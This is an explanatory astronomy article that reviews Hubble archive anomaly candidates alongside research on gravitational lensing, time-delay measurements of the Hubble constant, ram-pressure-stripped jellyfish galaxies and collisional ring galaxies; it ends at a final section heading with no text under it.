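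Results from the two methods only partly agree with cold dark matter. Treu reports that small haloes exist, including some below 10⁸ solar masses. This rules out many versions of "warm" dark matter, whose faster particles would have prevented small clumps from forming. But several of the clumps that astronomers have detected individually are denser than the standard theory predicts, and large brightness anomalies in quasars are more common than expected.

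One proposed explanation is self-interacting dark matter, in which the particles occasionally collide and some clumps eventually collapse to high density. In an analysis of 29 quasars with four images, observed with JWST, the data were 6 to 15 times more probable under such a model than under cold dark matter. This is suggestive but far from decisive, because an unmodelled disc in the lens galaxy can produce similar anomalies and simulations cannot yet follow the smallest clumps precisely enough. Treu also wants a larger sample before drawing a conclusion.

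The AnomalyMatch candidates could provide bright, detailed arcs for gravitational imaging, which detects clumps of mass from the small irregularities they cause in an arc. Researchers would have to use the calibrated Hubble images, because JPEG compression in the cutouts can create or erase these irregularities.

### Cluster maps and magnified galaxies

A single galaxy usually lenses one or two sources, while a deep Hubble or JWST image of a massive cluster can show tens of sources with several images each. Each set of images constrains where the mass lies. Because the sources are at different distances from us, they have different Einstein radii and sample the mass at different distances from the cluster's centre. Astronomers combine these constraints into a map of the cluster's total mass, which has to include many components because clusters are lumpy and often still merging.

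Colliding clusters have provided some of the strongest evidence for dark matter. In the Bullet Cluster, two clusters have passed through each other. Their hot gas, which makes up most of the ordinary matter, collided and fell behind the galaxies. Lensing maps show that most of the mass moved on with the galaxies, so most of it cannot be gas. The dark matter shows little sign of collisions between its particles, which limits how strongly they can interact at high speed. The self-interacting models that might explain the dense clumps avoid this limit by making collisions more likely at low speed.

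Observed clusters also produce more strongly lensed features than simulated ones. According to Treu, the gap shrinks when researchers match the two samples carefully and include other matter along the line of sight, but it remains unexplained. The 39 arcs can't help measure this gap because the archive overrepresents strong lenses. Hubble observed many clusters because they were already known to be strong lenses.

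Cluster lenses also magnify the galaxies behind them. At a redshift of 1.5, one Hubble pixel covers about 1,400 light years. If a lens stretches a galaxy by a factor of 4.3, one pixel along the arc covers about 320 light years of the galaxy. Magnification can be much higher for very small sources in exactly the right place. Astronomers have measured factors of several thousand, enough to make single stars visible in galaxies billions of light years away.

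O'Ryan and Gómez cite the Cosmic Snake as a famous example of an arc. It is a long, winding image of a galaxy at a redshift of about 1, behind a massive cluster. The cluster's gravity also produces a second image of the galaxy that is less stretched and less detailed. In 2018, Antonio Cava's team compared the two images to check the sizes and masses of the giant clumps of young stars that astronomers report in distant galaxies. In the sharpest parts of the arc, which show details down to about 100 light years, the clumps were smaller and less massive than they seemed in the blurrier image. Measurements of galaxies without such a lens have therefore probably overestimated the clumps' size and mass.

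### Time delays and the Hubble constant

A lensed quasar's brightness varies, and every variation appears in each of its images at a different time. The light for each image travels a different distance and passes through a different depth of the lens's gravity, which also delays it. The astronomer Sjur Refsdal pointed out in 1964 that the delays between images could be used to measure the Hubble constant, H₀, the present expansion rate of the universe. An H₀ of 70 kilometres per second per megaparsec means that a galaxy one megaparsec (3.26 million light years) farther away recedes 70 kilometres per second faster.

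The delay between images A and B is:

Δt = (D_Δt / c) · [τ(A) − τ(B)]

τ combines the effects of path length and gravity at each image, and comes from the lens model. D_Δt, the time-delay distance, combines the three distances in the problem:

D_Δt = (1 + z_l) · D_l D_s / D_ls

Here z_l is the redshift of the lens. All the distances are inversely proportional to H₀, so a shorter delay means faster expansion.

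For the simple galaxy model, the difference in τ is 2θ_E β, with both angles in radians. In the earlier example, with the source 0.3 arcseconds off centre, the delay is about 57 days if H₀ is 70, 59.4 days if it is 67.4, and 54.5 days if it is 73.5. The last two values of H₀ are at the centre of a major disagreement in cosmology, but the delays they give for this lens differ by only about five days.

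Astronomers can often measure the delay to within a few per cent by following the images with ground-based telescopes for years and shifting the brightness curves until they match. The lens model is harder to determine because of the mass-sheet degeneracy. If astronomers reduce the galaxy's mass in the model by 5% and add a thin, uniform sheet of matter to compensate, the images keep the same positions and relative brightness, so no picture of the lens, however sharp, can distinguish between the two models. But the predicted delays become 5% shorter, and the inferred H₀ falls by 5%.

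The speeds of stars in the lens galaxy are evidence of how its mass is distributed, and counts of galaxies near the line of sight show whether the light passes through more matter than average.

TDCOSMO, an international collaboration, has spent several years on this problem. Birrer, Cappellari and colleagues (2026), in *TDCOSMO 2026*, give its newest measurement and the values that came before it:

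| Analysis | Quasars with delays | H₀ | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, with an assumed mass profile | 7 | 74.2 | 2% |
| 2020, with a free mass sheet | 7 | 74.5 | 8% |
| 2020, as above plus 33 other lenses | 7 | 67.4 | 5% |
| 2025 | 8 | 71.6 | 5% |
| 2026 | 11 | 71.1 | 3% |

The first two rows show how much the mass sheet matters. They use the same quasars, but the error grew fourfold when the team stopped assuming it knew the shape of the galaxies' mass. The drop to 67.4 in the third row was within the errors. The team later realised that it had underestimated the uncertainty in the stellar speeds of the added lenses.

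The 2026 value of H₀ is 71.1 (+2.4/−2.3) kilometres per second per megaparsec. Birrer and colleagues had spectra showing how stars move in different parts of the lens galaxy for nine of the eleven systems, with the spectra for six coming from JWST. In 2025 they had such data for only one system. They also kept the values of H₀ hidden from themselves until they finished the analysis on 23 September 2026, and published the result unchanged. Hiding the values guards against the common temptation to stop looking for errors once the answer looks right.

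The result uses supernova measurements of the density of matter. The lenses alone give 70.6 (+3.9/−3.1). Other reasonable analysis choices changed the result by less than its uncertainty, mostly raising it.

### Between the early and the late universe

Measurements of H₀ fall into two groups. Studies of the early universe start from the cosmic microwave background, radiation released about 380,000 years after the Big Bang, and use the standard model of cosmology to calculate today's expansion rate. Data from the Planck satellite give 67.4 ± 0.5. Studies of the late universe measure the distances and redshifts of galaxies more directly. The most precise of these gives 73.50 ± 0.81. It combines several kinds of star and supernova in a "distance ladder", in which nearby objects calibrate more distant ones. If neither group contains an error, the standard model is incomplete.

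The TDCOSMO value lies between the two, about 1.6 standard deviations above Planck's and 1.0 below the distance ladder's, so it is closer to the ladder's but compatible with both. It is useful mainly because it is an independent measurement. A hidden error in the brightness of nearby stars could affect every step of the ladder but not a time delay.

A shorter companion letter, also titled *TDCOSMO 2026* (2026), tested whether the disagreement depends on the ladder. Combining the lenses with two other methods, without the ladder, gave a result that still differed from Planck's by 2.7 standard deviations. A different combination, which included some stellar distances but no supernovae, differed by 3.7. The ladder alone differs by more than 6. These tests make it harder to blame one faulty method. But 2.7 standard deviations is below the level at which physicists usually accept a discovery,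 and one of the methods in that combination relies on the ages of old star clusters, which are themselves uncertain.

Two approved JWST programmes will increase the number of four-image quasars with suitable infrared pictures from 3 to 19, and the number with detailed spectra from 6 to 18. The team expects the larger sample to reduce the error to 1.5%. If the value stayed at 71.1, it would then be about three standard deviations from Planck's and a little under two from the distance ladder's. That would count against the early-universe prediction without fully supporting the distance ladder's value.

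### What five known quasars add

O'Ryan and Gómez did not expect to find new lensed quasars in Hubble data, because these objects are so rare that each discovery usually leads to a paper. Measuring H₀ with one requires a quasar that varies noticeably, years of monitoring, redshifts for both the quasar and its lens galaxy, good spectra of that galaxy and a detailed lens model. Astronomers know of hundreds of lensed quasars, most with two images, but the TDCOSMO analysis includes only 11. O'Ryan and Gómez are therefore too optimistic when they write in CERN Courier that each of the fewer than 50 known systems with four images in a cross enables an independent measurement of H₀.

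The five quasars therefore do not change the value of H₀. Even if none were already in the TDCOSMO sample and all had equally good data, the error would shrink only from 3.3% to about 2.7%.

The cutouts are of little use for such work. Lens models can require image positions accurate to a few thousandths of an arcsecond, and a cutout's pixels are 50 thousandths wide. The brightness of the four points in F814W is also a poor guide to dark matter, since single stars in the lens galaxy can change it. The original Hubble images are more useful because they record the faint arcs of the quasar's host galaxy, which constrain the lens model. Eight of the eleven TDCOSMO models rely on Hubble images.

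The quasars could be more valuable as a test of AnomalyMatch. The published positions of known four-image quasars can be checked against archive records to count how many Hubble observed with the right camera and filter. Finding five of six in the cutouts would be impressive, but finding five of thirty would mean the search missed most of them. O'Ryan and Gómez don't report this count, which should exclude the quasar they added to the training set.

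## Jellyfish galaxies

A galaxy moving fast through the hot gas of a galaxy cluster can lose its own gas, which trails behind it in long streams. Young stars light up some of these streams, making the galaxy look like a jellyfish with tentacles. O'Ryan and Gómez list 35 such galaxies in their table, 18 of them unreferenced, but their data release has 37.

### How a cluster removes a galaxy's gas

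The gas in a cluster is extremely thin. *Ram Pressure Stripping in High-Density Environments* (Boselli, Fossati and Sun, 2021), a review of the subject, gives its density as 0.0001 to 0.01 particles per cubic centimetre. But galaxies typically move through the gas at 500 to 1,000 kilometres per second, so it blows against them like a wind. Astronomers call the pressure of this wind ram pressure. It is proportional to the square of the galaxy's speed, because a galaxy moving twice as fast runs into twice as much gas each second, and each gram hits it with twice the momentum.

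The gravity of the galaxy's disc holds its gas in place. Gunn and Gott (1972), in *Infall of Matter into Clusters of Galaxies*, compared the two forces, and astronomers still use their condition for stripping:

ρV² > 2πG Σ_stars Σ_gas

ρ is the mass density of the cluster gas, V is the part of the galaxy's speed at right angles to its disc, and G is the gravitational constant. Σ_stars and Σ_gas are the masses of stars and gas per unit area of the disc. A flat sheet of stars pulls nearby gas towards it with an acceleration of 2πGΣ_stars, and multiplying this by Σ_gas gives the force on each unit of area.

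If the cluster gas consists of protons at a density of 10⁻³ per cubic centimetre, and the galaxy moves through it face-on at 1,000 kilometres per second, the ram pressure is about 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹ dynes per square centimetre. That is some 60 million billion times lower than air pressure at sea level. The table compares the ram pressure with the pull of gravity in three parts of an illustrative disc. Surface densities are in solar masses per square parsec (a parsec is 3.26 light years).

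| Part of the disc | Σ_stars | Σ_gas | Hold of gravity (dynes per square centimetre) | Ram pressure divided by hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inner | 500 | 20 | 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.09 |
| Middle | 100 | 10 | 1.8 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.9 |
| Outer | 10 | 5 | 9 × 10⁻¹³ | 18 |

The wind easily removes gas from the outer disc, roughly matches gravity partway through the disc and has little effect further in, so stripping starts at the edge and moves inward. Nearer the cluster's centre, the cluster gas may be ten times denser and the galaxy may move twice as fast. The wind's pressure is then 40 times higher, enough to clear the inner disc as well.

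The stars stay behind because they are too small and dense for the wind to push. A tide pulls on both stars and gas, so a tidal tail usually contains old stars from the disc. The only stars in a stripped tail are those that formed in the tail itself.

The formula leaves out dark matter and treats stripping as instantaneous, but in simulations it generally predicts gas loss well. It is least reliable for a galaxy moving edge-on, where V is zero and the formula predicts no stripping, although friction between the hot and cold gas can still remove some. The ram pressure on a galaxy is also hard to infer from its position in the cluster. In simulations of a large cluster, Tonnesen and Bryan (2008) found that ram pressure at a given distance from the centre varied by well over a factor of ten. Differences in gas density and in speed contributed about equally.

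### Stars in the tails

Some of the stripped gas mixes with the hot gas around it, and some may fall back onto the disc when the galaxy reaches the outskirts of the cluster. Some cools into dense clouds and forms stars, which make the tail visible in an ordinary image.

Astronomers do not know exactly why stars form in only some tails. *The supersonic nature of jellyfish galaxies* (2026) links this star formation to the galaxy's Mach number, its speed divided by the speed of sound in the cluster gas. Among 17 jellyfish galaxies, those with higher Mach numbers formed more stars in their tails. The proposed reason is that shocks compress the gas while the cluster's magnetic field wraps around the tail. JO147, which has few new stars in its tail, had a Mach number of only 1.3 to 1.6, and radio observations found signs of an ordered magnetic field in only a small part of the tail.

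The paper concludes that stars cannot form in a tail unless the galaxy is moving at supersonic speed. This fits the data, but the paper counts only galaxies with star-forming tails as jellyfish, so the 17 include none with starless tails for comparison. If galaxies with starless tails move just as fast, speed alone cannot explain why stars form in some tails and not in others.

### What a "bow shock" means in an optical image

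O'Ryan and Gómez saw signs of stripping in many galaxies, including some with long tails and no companion that could have pulled them out. They called a galaxy a jellyfish only if it also had a bow shock on its leading side and belonged to a cluster.

Strictly speaking, a bow shock is a sudden rise in the density and temperature of the cluster gas ahead of a supersonic galaxy. In gas at 50 million degrees, sound travels at about 1,100 kilometres per second. The galaxy in the example above moves more slowly than that, so it would lose its outer gas without producing a bow shock. An F814W image could not show a bow shock even if there were one, because it does not record the cluster's hot gas.

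Ram pressure compresses the gas on the galaxy's leading side. The compressed gas forms stars, which can appear in an image as a bright, curved edge. This edge is presumably what O'Ryan and Gómez mean by a bow shock.

A bright edge is good evidence of stripping but not proof, because a prominent spiral arm or a recent collision can also brighten one side of a disc. In *The MUSE view of ram pressure stripped galaxies in clusters*, Poggianti, Vulcani and colleagues (2025) describe a half ring of very bright star-forming regions on one side of the galaxy JO13. They consider this a strong sign of ram pressure, even though little gas lies outside the disc. The wind can also bend a galaxy's gas and dust into a convex curve, as Astronomy magazine describes in a Hubble picture of NGC 4402.

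Other filters are better than F814W for finding young stars, which are brightest in blue and ultraviolet light. F814W records light emitted as blue only from galaxies at redshifts near 0.9. Hot hydrogen's line at 656.3 nanometres falls within the filter at redshifts from about 0.08 to 0.46, but the filter records it together with starlight from a much wider band.

To confirm stripping, astronomers need to observe the gas itself. Radio telescopes can detect cold hydrogen in a tail, X-ray telescopes can detect hot gas, and spectra taken across the galaxy show how its gas and stars move. If gas streams away on one side while the stars rotate normally, ram pressure is the likely cause. If the stars' motions are also chaotic, a collision is more likely.

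### How often candidates turn out to be real

The best check on candidates chosen from images comes from GASP, a survey that used the MUSE spectrograph on the Very Large Telescope in Chile. Poggianti and colleagues observed 64 candidates, all selected from blue-light images, in clusters at redshifts of 0.04 to 0.07. The spectra confirmed 57 (89%). Of the other seven, three were mergers, two were probably interacting with a neighbour, one was a chance alignment and one remained uncertain.

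At the same success rate, about 31 of the 35 Hubble candidates would be real. That is probably optimistic, because the GASP team selected its candidates from images better suited to showing young stars, while O'Ryan worked with single-filter cutouts and no redshifts. But he also required a bright leading edge, which may have excluded some doubtful cases.

Requiring jellyfish galaxies to be in a cluster is sensible because identifying them from images is much less reliable elsewhere. The disturbances in 27 GASP galaxies outside clusters had many causes, including collisions and infalling gas. Bellhouse, Jaffé and colleagues (2026), in *Fishing for Jellyfish Galaxies*, cite contamination of about 10% for candidates in clusters and about 70% for those outside.

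O'Ryan and Gómez do not explain how they decided that a galaxy belonged to a cluster. A galaxy may look like a member when it lies in front of or behind the cluster. Three of the confirmed GASP galaxies were in background clusters or groups rather than the cluster under study. Anyone who wants to use the 18 unreferenced candidates should first compare each galaxy's redshift with that of its supposed cluster.

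The two requirements also exclude real cases. Ram pressure also acts in smaller groups of galaxies, but a galaxy stripped in one of these groups could not count as a jellyfish. Some of these galaxies ended up among the objects with no recognisable type. Cluster galaxies that looked distorted but had no bright edge mostly went into the "odd" class. The number of stripped galaxies among the 1,339 objects could therefore be well above 35.

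### Tails that the cutouts may have hidden

The search probably missed other jellyfish galaxies because the cutouts' contrast settings show faint tails poorly. In the images given to the network, these galaxies may have looked like ordinary discs.

A long tail may also extend beyond the cutout. Under GASP's definition, a jellyfish galaxy has a gas tail at least as long as its disc is wide. If the disc is 60,000 light years across, the tail ends at least 90,000 light years from the galaxy's centre. At a redshift of 0.3, a cutout centred on the galaxy extends only about 54,000 light years to each side.

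Some stripping is almost invisible in starlight, even with better images. A few GASP candidates with the weakest signs in blue light had spectacular gas tails. The team also observed four star-forming cluster galaxies that looked undisturbed and found that three were losing gas. Observing gas directly also gives an incomplete list, because some galaxies have long tails of cold hydrogen that contain few young stars or little hot gas, and others show the reverse.

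Users can recover some detail by adjusting the contrast of the original Hubble images. *Euclid* (2025), a study of stripped galaxies in the nearby Perseus cluster, notes that sharp optical images can resolve knots of young stars only 160 to 330 light years across. In more distant clusters, the knots blur into a faint streak.

### How clusters stop star formation

Spirals are less common in clusters than elsewhere, and those in clusters tend to have less cold gas and form fewer stars. One explanation is ram pressure, which should stop star formation at the edge of the disc first. Another is "starvation", in which a cluster cuts off a galaxy's supply of fresh gas and the galaxy slowly uses up what it has.

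JO23, a GASP galaxy, shows this sequence. Poggianti and colleagues modelled the ages of its stars and found that between 20 and 570 million years ago it was forming stars over a large central area and in a tail to the south-west. It now forms them only near its centre, where the last of its gas remains. Three other GASP candidates have similarly shrunken gas discs. The team regards this as a late stage of stripping, before the galaxy loses its remaining gas and stops forming stars.

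A comparison in the nearby Coma cluster supports the same conclusion. Broderick, Roberts and Hudson (2025), in *Truncated star formation and ram pressure stripping in the Coma Cluster*, measured star formation relative to the mass of existing stars in 45 galaxies. This ratio fell more steeply towards the edge of the galaxies than it does in galaxies outside clusters. A simple model of slow decline followed by rapid stripping reproduced the difference. The good fit shows that ram pressure is sufficient, though other combinations of processes might fit as well.

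To measure how common stripping is, Bellhouse and colleagues had volunteers inspect 49,703 disc galaxies in and around 79 clusters and groups. The volunteers picked out 6,739 candidates. O'Ryan and Gómez wrote in 2025 that samples rarely exceeded 200, which is no longer true for candidates. The share of candidates rose from about 10% in groups to 20–30% in massive clusters. The candidates were also moving faster relative to their clusters than other members, as expected of recent arrivals.

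To check the volunteers, specialists classified 403 galaxies in one cluster. They agreed with 63% of the volunteers' candidates, and the volunteers had found 57% of the galaxies the specialists identified as jellyfish. The false candidates and the missed galaxies nearly cancel in the total, so the overall percentages may be about right even though many individual labels are wrong. If false candidates are more common in groups than in clusters, the real increase with cluster mass is steeper than measured.

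Astronomers still disagree about which galaxies ram pressure can stop from forming stars completely. *A Review of Galaxy Quenching* (2026) considers it a viable explanation for at least some satellites, namely low-mass galaxies in massive clusters. GASP found strong stripping in a much wider range of galaxies, from 6 × 10⁸ to 3 × 10¹¹ solar masses, including some in clusters no larger than Virgo. The two results are compatible because a massive galaxy can grow a large tail and still keep enough gas near its centre to form stars.

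*An extreme ram-pressure stripping event in a protocluster at redshift 4.3* (2026) describes a possible exception from when the universe was about 1.4 billion years old. A massive galaxy called C26 has lost most of its cold gas, which the paper attributes mainly to ram pressure. The paper argues that ram pressure can stop star formation in massive galaxies too, but C26 is a single case and is still forming some stars.

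### Does stripping boost star formation first?

Ram pressure can compress gas before removing it, so a galaxy may briefly form stars faster. The main evidence again comes from GASP. *The interplay between Active Galactic Nuclei and Ram-pressure stripping* (2025) summarises a comparison of 42 stripped galaxies with 32 undisturbed ones. At the same mass, the stripped galaxies formed stars about 60% faster on average. *Stellar Bars in Jellyfish Galaxies* (2025) cites further work that found increased star formation in both discs and tails. It also suggests that a bar, an elongated band of stars across a galaxy's centre, may work with ram pressure to drive gas inwards.

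More recent results suggest a smaller or more local effect. In *The SAMI Galaxy Survey* (2026), star formation near the centres of stripped galaxies was about normal or slightly raised, and leaving out one galaxy changed the average a lot. *Early Results from the Coma Legacy IFU Survey (CLIFS)* (2026) reports evidence of faster star formation along the leading edge, but cautions that many earlier samples selected galaxies for the young stars in their tails. This favours galaxies that are forming stars quickly.

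The boost is probably real in some galaxies, but 60% may be too high for stripped galaxies in general. The 35 Hubble candidates cannot show how large the boost typically is, because O'Ryan chose them partly for a bright edge, which suggests star formation.

In a young cluster at redshift 2.51, most stripped galaxies are forming stars unusually fast, while a stripped galaxy at redshift 3.06 has abruptly stopped. The C26 study places its galaxy between these two stages. This sequence is plausible, but it combines galaxies from different clusters and periods.

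### Does it feed black holes?

Ram pressure, like a merger, may drive gas inwards and so feed the central black hole. About 46% of the GASP galaxies had active nuclei, compared with about 28% of galaxies outside clusters. The share was 56% for jellyfish galaxies and 33% for galaxies at earlier or later stages of stripping.

Mass may explain part of the second difference. The typical GASP jellyfish has five times the stellar mass of the less severely stripped galaxies, and active nuclei are more common in massive jellyfish galaxies than in small ones. Comparisons at equal mass are therefore more useful. *Jellyfish galaxies with the IllustrisTNG simulations* (2025) compared simulated galaxies this way and found active nuclei more often in jellyfish than in other galaxies, though the difference was less clear at low masses. The paper also compares its results with an observed sample of 115 stripped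 galaxies, which shows a similar excess.

The simulations support the idea that stripping can feed black holes, but they depend on simplified rules for how black holes take in gas. Some observational studies have found no link, and Bellhouse and colleagues say ram pressure rarely triggers active nuclei. A fairer test would compare stripped galaxies, identified from their gas alone, with undisturbed galaxies of the same mass.

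## Ring galaxies

A collisional ring galaxy can form when a companion galaxy falls through the middle of a disc and turns it into a ring. The effect can be much more symmetrical than that of ram pressure, which pushes on a galaxy from one side. O'Ryan and Gómez list two collisional ring galaxies, both unreferenced. They also list 12 ordinary ring galaxies, in which a large gap separates the centre from a ring at the edge of the disc. Seven of these are unreferenced.

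### How a collision makes a ring

Lynds and Toomre (1976), in *On the Interpretation of Ring Galaxies*, explained the process with an imaginary accident in the solar system. A second star as heavy as the Sun falls along the axis of the Earth's orbit, passes through the Sun and leaves on the other side. For five or six weeks its gravity adds to the Sun's, and the Earth moves inwards. When the star has gone, the Earth swings back out, eventually to 5.5 times its present distance. Mercury, Venus and Mars do the same at slightly different rates, and for several months all four planets move outwards together at about the same distance from the Sun.

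Stars in a disc crowd into a ring as they rebound. The ring is a density wave, a moving crowded region that stars enter and leave. Gas clouds collide and pile up in the ring, where they form new stars.

In Toomre's early experiments, the intruder made a ring only if it hit within the central 15% of the disc's radius, at no more than 30 to 45 degrees from the axis. A pass within about 1.5 radii is enough to draw out tidal tails, so the target area for a ring is only a hundredth as large. About 29% of directions lie within 45 degrees of the axis. Multiplying the two fractions gives one ring for every 340 or so strong tidal encounters, close to Lynds and Toomre's own rough estimate of one in 300.

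A slightly off-centre collision still makes a ring, but it displaces the galaxy's nucleus, sometimes so far that the nucleus seems to be part of the ring. This may be why some rings look empty.

### Rings that form without a collision

Vizgan, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) report in *JWST's PEARLS* that about 20% of spiral galaxies have a ring, and they attribute most of these rings to resonances. In a barred galaxy, the rotating bar of stars at the centre tugs on the gas around it. At certain distances from the centre, gas repeatedly meets the bar at the same points of its orbit, so the small tugs add up, like well-timed pushes on a swing. The tugs move gas inwards or outwards until it collects near these distances and forms stars.

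*Identifying Ring Galaxies in DESI Legacy Imaging Surveys Using Machine Learning Methods* (2025) also describes rings that form after a minor encounter with a smaller galaxy. They include accretion rings, made of captured material, and polar rings, which pass over a galaxy's poles.

O'Ryan and Gómez write that samples of ordinary ring galaxies typically contain several hundred objects, but recent samples are far larger. *Automated Detection of Galactic Rings from SDSS Images* (2024) lists 4,855 galaxies that a network identified as ringed with more than 90% confidence, and 2,087 with both a ring and a bar. A search of another survey produced 33,993 candidates, and *Detecting Galactic Rings in the DESI Legacy Imaging Surveys* (2025) has 62,962. Collisional rings are much scarcer and make up about 0.01% of nearby galaxies.

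The 12 ordinary rings from Hubble therefore add little to the total. The search was also poorly suited to nearby rings. At a redshift of 0.1, a ring with a radius of 10 kiloparsecs (about 33,000 light years) has an apparent radius of 5.4 arcseconds, too large to fit in a cutout.

### The age of a collisional ring

If a ring started at the centre and expanded at a constant speed, its age is its radius divided by that speed. At 100 kilometres per second, a ring takes 3.09 × 10¹⁵ seconds, or about 98 million years, to reach a radius of 10 kiloparsecs (3.09 × 10¹⁷ kilometres).

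Astronomers can work out a ring's radius from an image and a redshift. The ring grows too slowly for images to show it, so they measure its expansion speed from shifts in its spectrum. A tilted ring looks like an ellipse. Rotation produces the largest shifts at the ends of the long axis and expansion at the ends of the short axis, so astronomers can separate the two. The method fails for a ring seen exactly face-on, because none of its expansion is towards or away from us.

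Estimates of a ring's expansion speed can be uncertain, as Arp 143 shows. *The Detection of Massive Molecular Complexes in the Ring Galaxy System* gives an expansion speed of 118 ± 30 kilometres per second for its hydrogen, and an age of about 60 million years. Chow-Martínez, Robleto-Orús and colleagues (2026), in *Integral Field Spectroscopy of Collisional Ring Galaxies I*, used spectra to estimate the ages of stars across the disc. The youngest stars near the centre of Arp 143 were about 300 million years old, which implies an average speed of only 33 kilometres per second. For VII Zw 466, the stars gave the higher speed, 108 kilometres per second, compared with 32 from the gas.

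The team suggests that the waves did not expand at a steady speed, because the gas indicates their present speed and the stars indicate their average speed since the collision. Older stars mixed in near the centre could also make Arp 143 seem too old, but that would not explain the result for VII Zw 466.

### The Cartwheel and the wake of the wave

The Cartwheel, at a redshift of 0.03, has two rings joined by spokes and is the standard example of a collisional ring galaxy. *Optical Color Gradients in Star-Forming Ring Galaxies* lists four measurements of the outward speed of matter in its outer ring: 89, 53, 30 and 13–17 kilometres per second. For a ring about 25 kiloparsecs in radius, the highest speed gives an age of 275 million years and the lowest about 1.6 billion.

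Part of the explanation is that a wave can travel faster than the matter it passes through. *Propagation velocities of gas rings in collisional ring galaxies* estimates the wave's speed by comparing the ring's position in different kinds of light. Glowing hydrogen, which marks the newest stars, lies farther out than the peak of infrared starlight. The gap implies a speed of about 100 kilometres per second, and so a ring no more than 250 million years old.

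The Cartwheel also lets astronomers test how density waves start star formation. In ordinary spirals, they have to separate the effects of waves from everything else that happens in the disc. A collisional ring has a known cause, an approximate starting time and a simple geometry, and the disc survives well enough to study. *Why Study Rings?* compares such a ring to a galaxy-scale perturbation experiment.

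In the classical model, the wave triggers star formation as it passes and leaves the new stars behind, so their ages should increase from the ring towards the centre. A 2018 simulation by Florent Renaud's team predicts instead that the wave drags many of the stars along, so the ring should contain stars formed at all times since the collision.

Ditrani, Longhetti and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the unusual life of the Cartwheel galaxy using stellar populations*, found that more than 85% of the stellar mass in the outer ring formed in a burst that began about 300 million years ago. The nucleus and inner ring consist mostly of much older stars. This supports the idea that the wave drags stars with it, although the ring in the simulation lasts less than 100 million years, which is too short to explain the age of the outer ring's stars. Chow-Martínez and colleagues also found signs of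 dragging in Arp 143 and VII Zw 466, along with the age gradient that the classical model predicts. The wave probably carries some stars with it and leaves others behind.

### The Bullseye's nine rings

A disc can rebound more than once, and each rebound makes another ring inside the last. Pasha, van Dokkum and colleagues (2025), in *The Bullseye*, identified nine rings in the galaxy LEDA 1313424, where no earlier collisional ring galaxy had shown more than three. They compared the radii with a simple formula:

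*r*ᵢ / *r*ᵢ₊₁ = (2*i* + 1) / (2*i* − 1)

The index *i* numbers the rings in the order they formed, starting with the outermost. The formula assumes that stars orbit at the same speed at every radius, so a star three times as far out takes three times as long to swing in and out. Stars in the first ring have completed half a cycle of this motion and stars in the second have completed one and a half, so the first ring should be three times as large as the second. The second should be 1.67 times as large as the third, and the third 1.40 times as large as the fourth.

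The sizes of the Bullseye's two bright blue rings have a ratio of almost exactly 1.4, so the team identified them as the third and fourth rings. The formula then predicted a larger second ring, and a telescope designed for faint light detected one about 10% larger than predicted. The first ring should be too faint to see. The match is impressive, but the team traced several of the inner rings from partial arcs and chose the numbering that fitted best.

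The collision's date is less certain. Pasha and colleagues identify a small blue galaxy nearby as the intruder, because gas between it and the Bullseye has velocities ranging from one galaxy's to the other's. The intruder's speed relative to the Bullseye is 525 kilometres per second along our line of sight. If it left along the disc's axis, which is 41.9 degrees from our line of sight, its full speed is 705 kilometres per second. The team divides a distance of 40.6 kiloparsecs by this speed and gets 56 million years. But 40.6 kiloparsecs is only the part of the separation along our line of sight. The two galaxies are 36.4 kiloparsecs apart on the sky, so the full distance is 36.4 / sin 41.9°, or 54.5 kiloparsecs. At the same speed, the intruder would have taken about 76 million years to travel that far.

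Even this time seems too short for the rings. The third ring is about 30 kiloparsecs in radius, and to reach that size in the time available it would have had to expand at nearly 400 kilometres per second, faster than the galaxy's measured rotation speed of about 370. In the theory behind the formula, the third ring's stars have completed two and a half swings. At the measured rotation speed, each swing takes about 350 million years at that radius, so the rings would be nearly 900 million years old. This estimate is rough because it assumes the same rotation speed throughout the disc, but a discrepancy of more than a factor of ten needs explaining.

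The case that all nine features are rings also depends partly on the age. Tightly wound spiral arms can look similar, but Pasha and colleagues consider them unlikely, partly because arms would take hundreds of millions of years to develop. The team has since taken spectra of all the rings, which should give a better age estimate.

### The two Hubble candidates

O'Ryan and Gómez classified a ring as collisional if it was much more luminous than an ordinary ring, had a bent or disturbed disc, and perhaps had another galaxy nearby. They also compared the two candidates with known examples. These are reasonable clues, but any of them can lead to a wrong classification.

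The search had no redshifts, so a ring that looks luminous may just be close. A spiral arm or an unrelated encounter can make an ordinary ring look bent. A neighbour may be far behind the ring, as one of the galaxies beside VII Zw 466 is. The real intruder can also lie outside the cutout, since in Lynds and Toomre's model it is about one ring diameter from the disc. Some of the 12 "ordinary" rings could therefore be collisional.

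Even some known examples are unreliable. *Ring Galaxies* (1985) reported that the gas in NGC 2793 moves as the collision model predicts. Chow-Martínez and colleagues have now rejected a collisional origin for the galaxy because its youngest stars show no sign of getting older towards the centre.

ESA/Hubble's *An anomaly from Hubble's archive* (2026) shows one of the two candidates, in the constellation Boötes. The picture is 6.6 arcseconds across and combines the F814W image with one taken in blue light. It shows a mostly red ring with bright spots around it, an arm sticking out on one side and a dark centre.

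An off-centre collision could explain much of this. It can push the nucleus into the ring, where the nucleus would look like one of the spots. A tilted impact can make one side so bright that the galaxy resembles a one-armed spiral. The red colour is harder to explain, because young stars usually make collisional rings blue. Dust could redden the ring, and the colours in a press picture also depend on image processing.

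### Telling a ring from a lens

A ring of stars can also look like an Einstein ring. The dark centre of the Boötes object is evidence against lensing, because a galaxy massive enough to bend light into a ring should normally be visible there.

Vizgan and colleagues studied a harder case, a red centre inside a blue ring with three bright clumps. Other astronomers had suggested it was a lens. The ring's radius is 0.25 arcseconds, or five pixels in a Hubble cutout. Its spectrum shows emission lines at a redshift of 4.01, and the colours of the centre and clumps fit the same distance. The clumps also differ in colour, which lensing alone would not explain. The team favours a collisional ring but can't rule out a lens at a redshift of about 1.7, because the spectrum is too coarse to show how the gas moves. They warn that distant rings could significantly contaminate searches for lenses.

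As with arcs, separate redshifts for the centre and the ring would settle most cases, but proving a collision takes more evidence. Perna, Arribas and colleagues (2025), in *GA-NIFS*, used detailed JWST spectra to study a ring at a redshift of 3.08. They found that the ring was expanding at about 200 kilometres per second, that the most recent star formation was mainly in the ring, and that a likely intruder was moving away at about 425 kilometres per second. Even so, they couldn't completely rule out that a young bar had formed the ring. Earlier Hubble images had not clearly shown the ring.

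### Ring counts and collision rates

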